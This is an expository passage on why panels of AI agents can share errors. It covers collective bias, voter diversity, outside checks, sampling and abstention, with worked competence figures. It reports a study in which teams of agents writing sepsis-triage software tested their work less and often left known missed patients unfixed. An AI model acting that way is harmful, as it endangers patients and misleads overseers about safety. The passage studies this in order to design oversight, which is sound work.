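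Groups can also develop leanings that their members did not start with. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), agents that showed no preference when tested alone came to favour particular conventions after repeated interactions, because they had each built up different memories. Testing agents one at a time may therefore not reveal how the group will lean, although this leaning was not an error, since a convention has no correct answer. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) studied models with up to 9 billion parameters and found that some reached confident agreement on false claims, and that how the agents were connected had little influence on the outcome. The paper suggests pairing a model with another on claims known to be false, to see which way its beliefs drift, before using it in a group.

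Agents that divide up a task can also fail to correct one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams at writing software that decides which patients to treat for sepsis. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. The instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep costs low, but it was impossible to do both. The share of sepsis cases caught was lower for a team's software than for a single agent's, by 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and by about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6.

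Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The teams had tested the complete software less often, and when they saw that it missed patients, they were less likely to fix it. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted statistically for 84 percent of the gap. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements. The teams in this study did not vote, and because the two goals conflicted, a lower safety score was partly a choice rather than a mistake. But the study shows that competence can fall when agents join a group, and that adding reviewers with the same habits may not restore it.

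### Adding different voters

A more varied panel can correct a shared error on a hard problem only by raising average competence above one half. Suppose the current agents have competence 0.3 on one type of question, and a differently trained model has competence 0.6. If a large panel contains equal numbers of both, average competence is 0.45 and the majority is still almost always wrong. The new agents must make up more than two thirds of the panel to raise the average above one half. They must also be competent enough on easy problems to keep the average there above one half.

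The measurements suggest that using different models helps, but not reliably. Li and Hai found that errors are less correlated between model families than between samples of one model, but Liu's mixed panels clearly beat repeated samples on only one of three tests. New training does not help when the question itself would mislead any reader.

Giving copies of one model different roles seems to add less. Choi and colleagues told copies of Qwen to answer in roles such as mathematician, lawyer and economist. On school mathematics, the vote was right 93.7 percent of the time with these roles and 94.0 percent without them. On professional medicine, the roles raised the vote's accuracy from 79.4 to 82.4 percent. Roles change what a model attends to, but every copy still has the same gaps in its knowledge.

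Different information can do more, because it changes what the agents know. An agent that compares the files in a folder with those in the backup has evidence that agents reading the same log cannot supply, however many there are. But the evidence must bear on the whole question, because agents that each check one random file can all be misled.

People also add variety. Kohli estimated that nine AI judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent voters, and ten human annotators about as much as 5.8. If a person is as competent as each of those judges and makes errors unrelated to theirs, the person's vote deserves the weight of about four of theirs. Even with this extra weight, the person would be outvoted when all nine agree, so on questions where the models share a misconception, the person needs the power to stop the decision. A person who reads the models' answers first may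 also adopt their mistake.

### Checks from outside the vote

Running a program, checking a proof or opening a file can correct a unanimous panel's error because the result depends on the correct answer and not on the agents' shared training or misconception. For example, a computer that compares two folders file by file will detect a file that is missing from one of them, even if every agent believes the folders are identical.

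An imperfect check can still help correct the panel's errors. Suppose the large panel of deletion agents is right 80 percent of the time, and the check's errors are unrelated to the panel's. If the check is right 95 percent of the time, the two disagree on 23 percent of questions, and the check is right in about five out of six of those. If the check is right only 70 percent of the time, the panel is more often right when they disagree. With two possible answers, the company should follow the check over the panel only if the check is more accurate on questions of that kind. Whichever is more accurate, a disagreement is a reason to look more closely.

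A check is not independent if the misconception behind the agents' error also shaped the check. Agents that misunderstand what a program should do can write tests that an incorrect program passes. A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but the agents may have stated the wrong theorem. Someone outside the panel should therefore write or review the specification.

An experiment by Choi and colleagues indicates how much a reliable check might add to discussion. They let agents debate as before, but did not let an agent change its answer once it was correct. On formal logic, accuracy after five rounds rose from 50 to 68 percent. The average over all seven tests reached 83 percent, compared with 77 percent for a plain vote. Part of the gain comes from lucky guesses, since an agent that keeps changing its answer will sometimes guess correctly. No company has a perfect answer key for new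 questions, but tests and proof checkers can check some answers in programming and mathematics.

A company that cannot check every decision can check a sample. A few known answers are enough to tell agents with a competence of 0.7 from agents with a competence of 0.3, which is impossible from votes alone, however many there are. Finding a rare weakness takes a larger sample. If 1 percent of questions are of a type that the panel gets wrong, the company must check about 300 random decisions to have a 95 percent chance of finding one of that type. It does better to sample separately from types of question that it can recognise in advance, such as those about folders with customer records.

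### Abstaining when the vote is close

A panel can also decline to decide and send the question to a person. For independent voters of equal competence, List's formula shows how large the majority's lead must be to reach the required confidence, and the panel decides only if the lead is that large. When the votes have shared causes, how well this rule works depends on whether the agents disagree on hard questions.

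Suppose a panel of 11 abstains unless at least eight agents agree, and four fifths of questions are easy. The table compares the deletion agents with agents that are better on easy questions and only slightly more likely to be wrong than right on hard ones.

| Competence on easy and hard questions | Accuracy, always deciding | Accuracy when it decides | Abstains on easy questions | Abstains on hard questions |
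|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 75% | 80% | 43% | 43% |
| 0.9 and 0.45 | 87% | 95% | 2% | 75% |

Abstaining works well in the bottom row because a close vote indicates a hard question. In the top row, the panel splits equally often on both kinds of question, so it refers 43 percent of all questions to a person and removes only scattered errors. No matter how large a lead the company requires, at most 80 percent of the remaining decisions will be right.

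A company that has people review only the close votes will miss the errors on which its agents agree most. People should also review a random sample of unanimous decisions, sampling more often where a mistake would do more harm.
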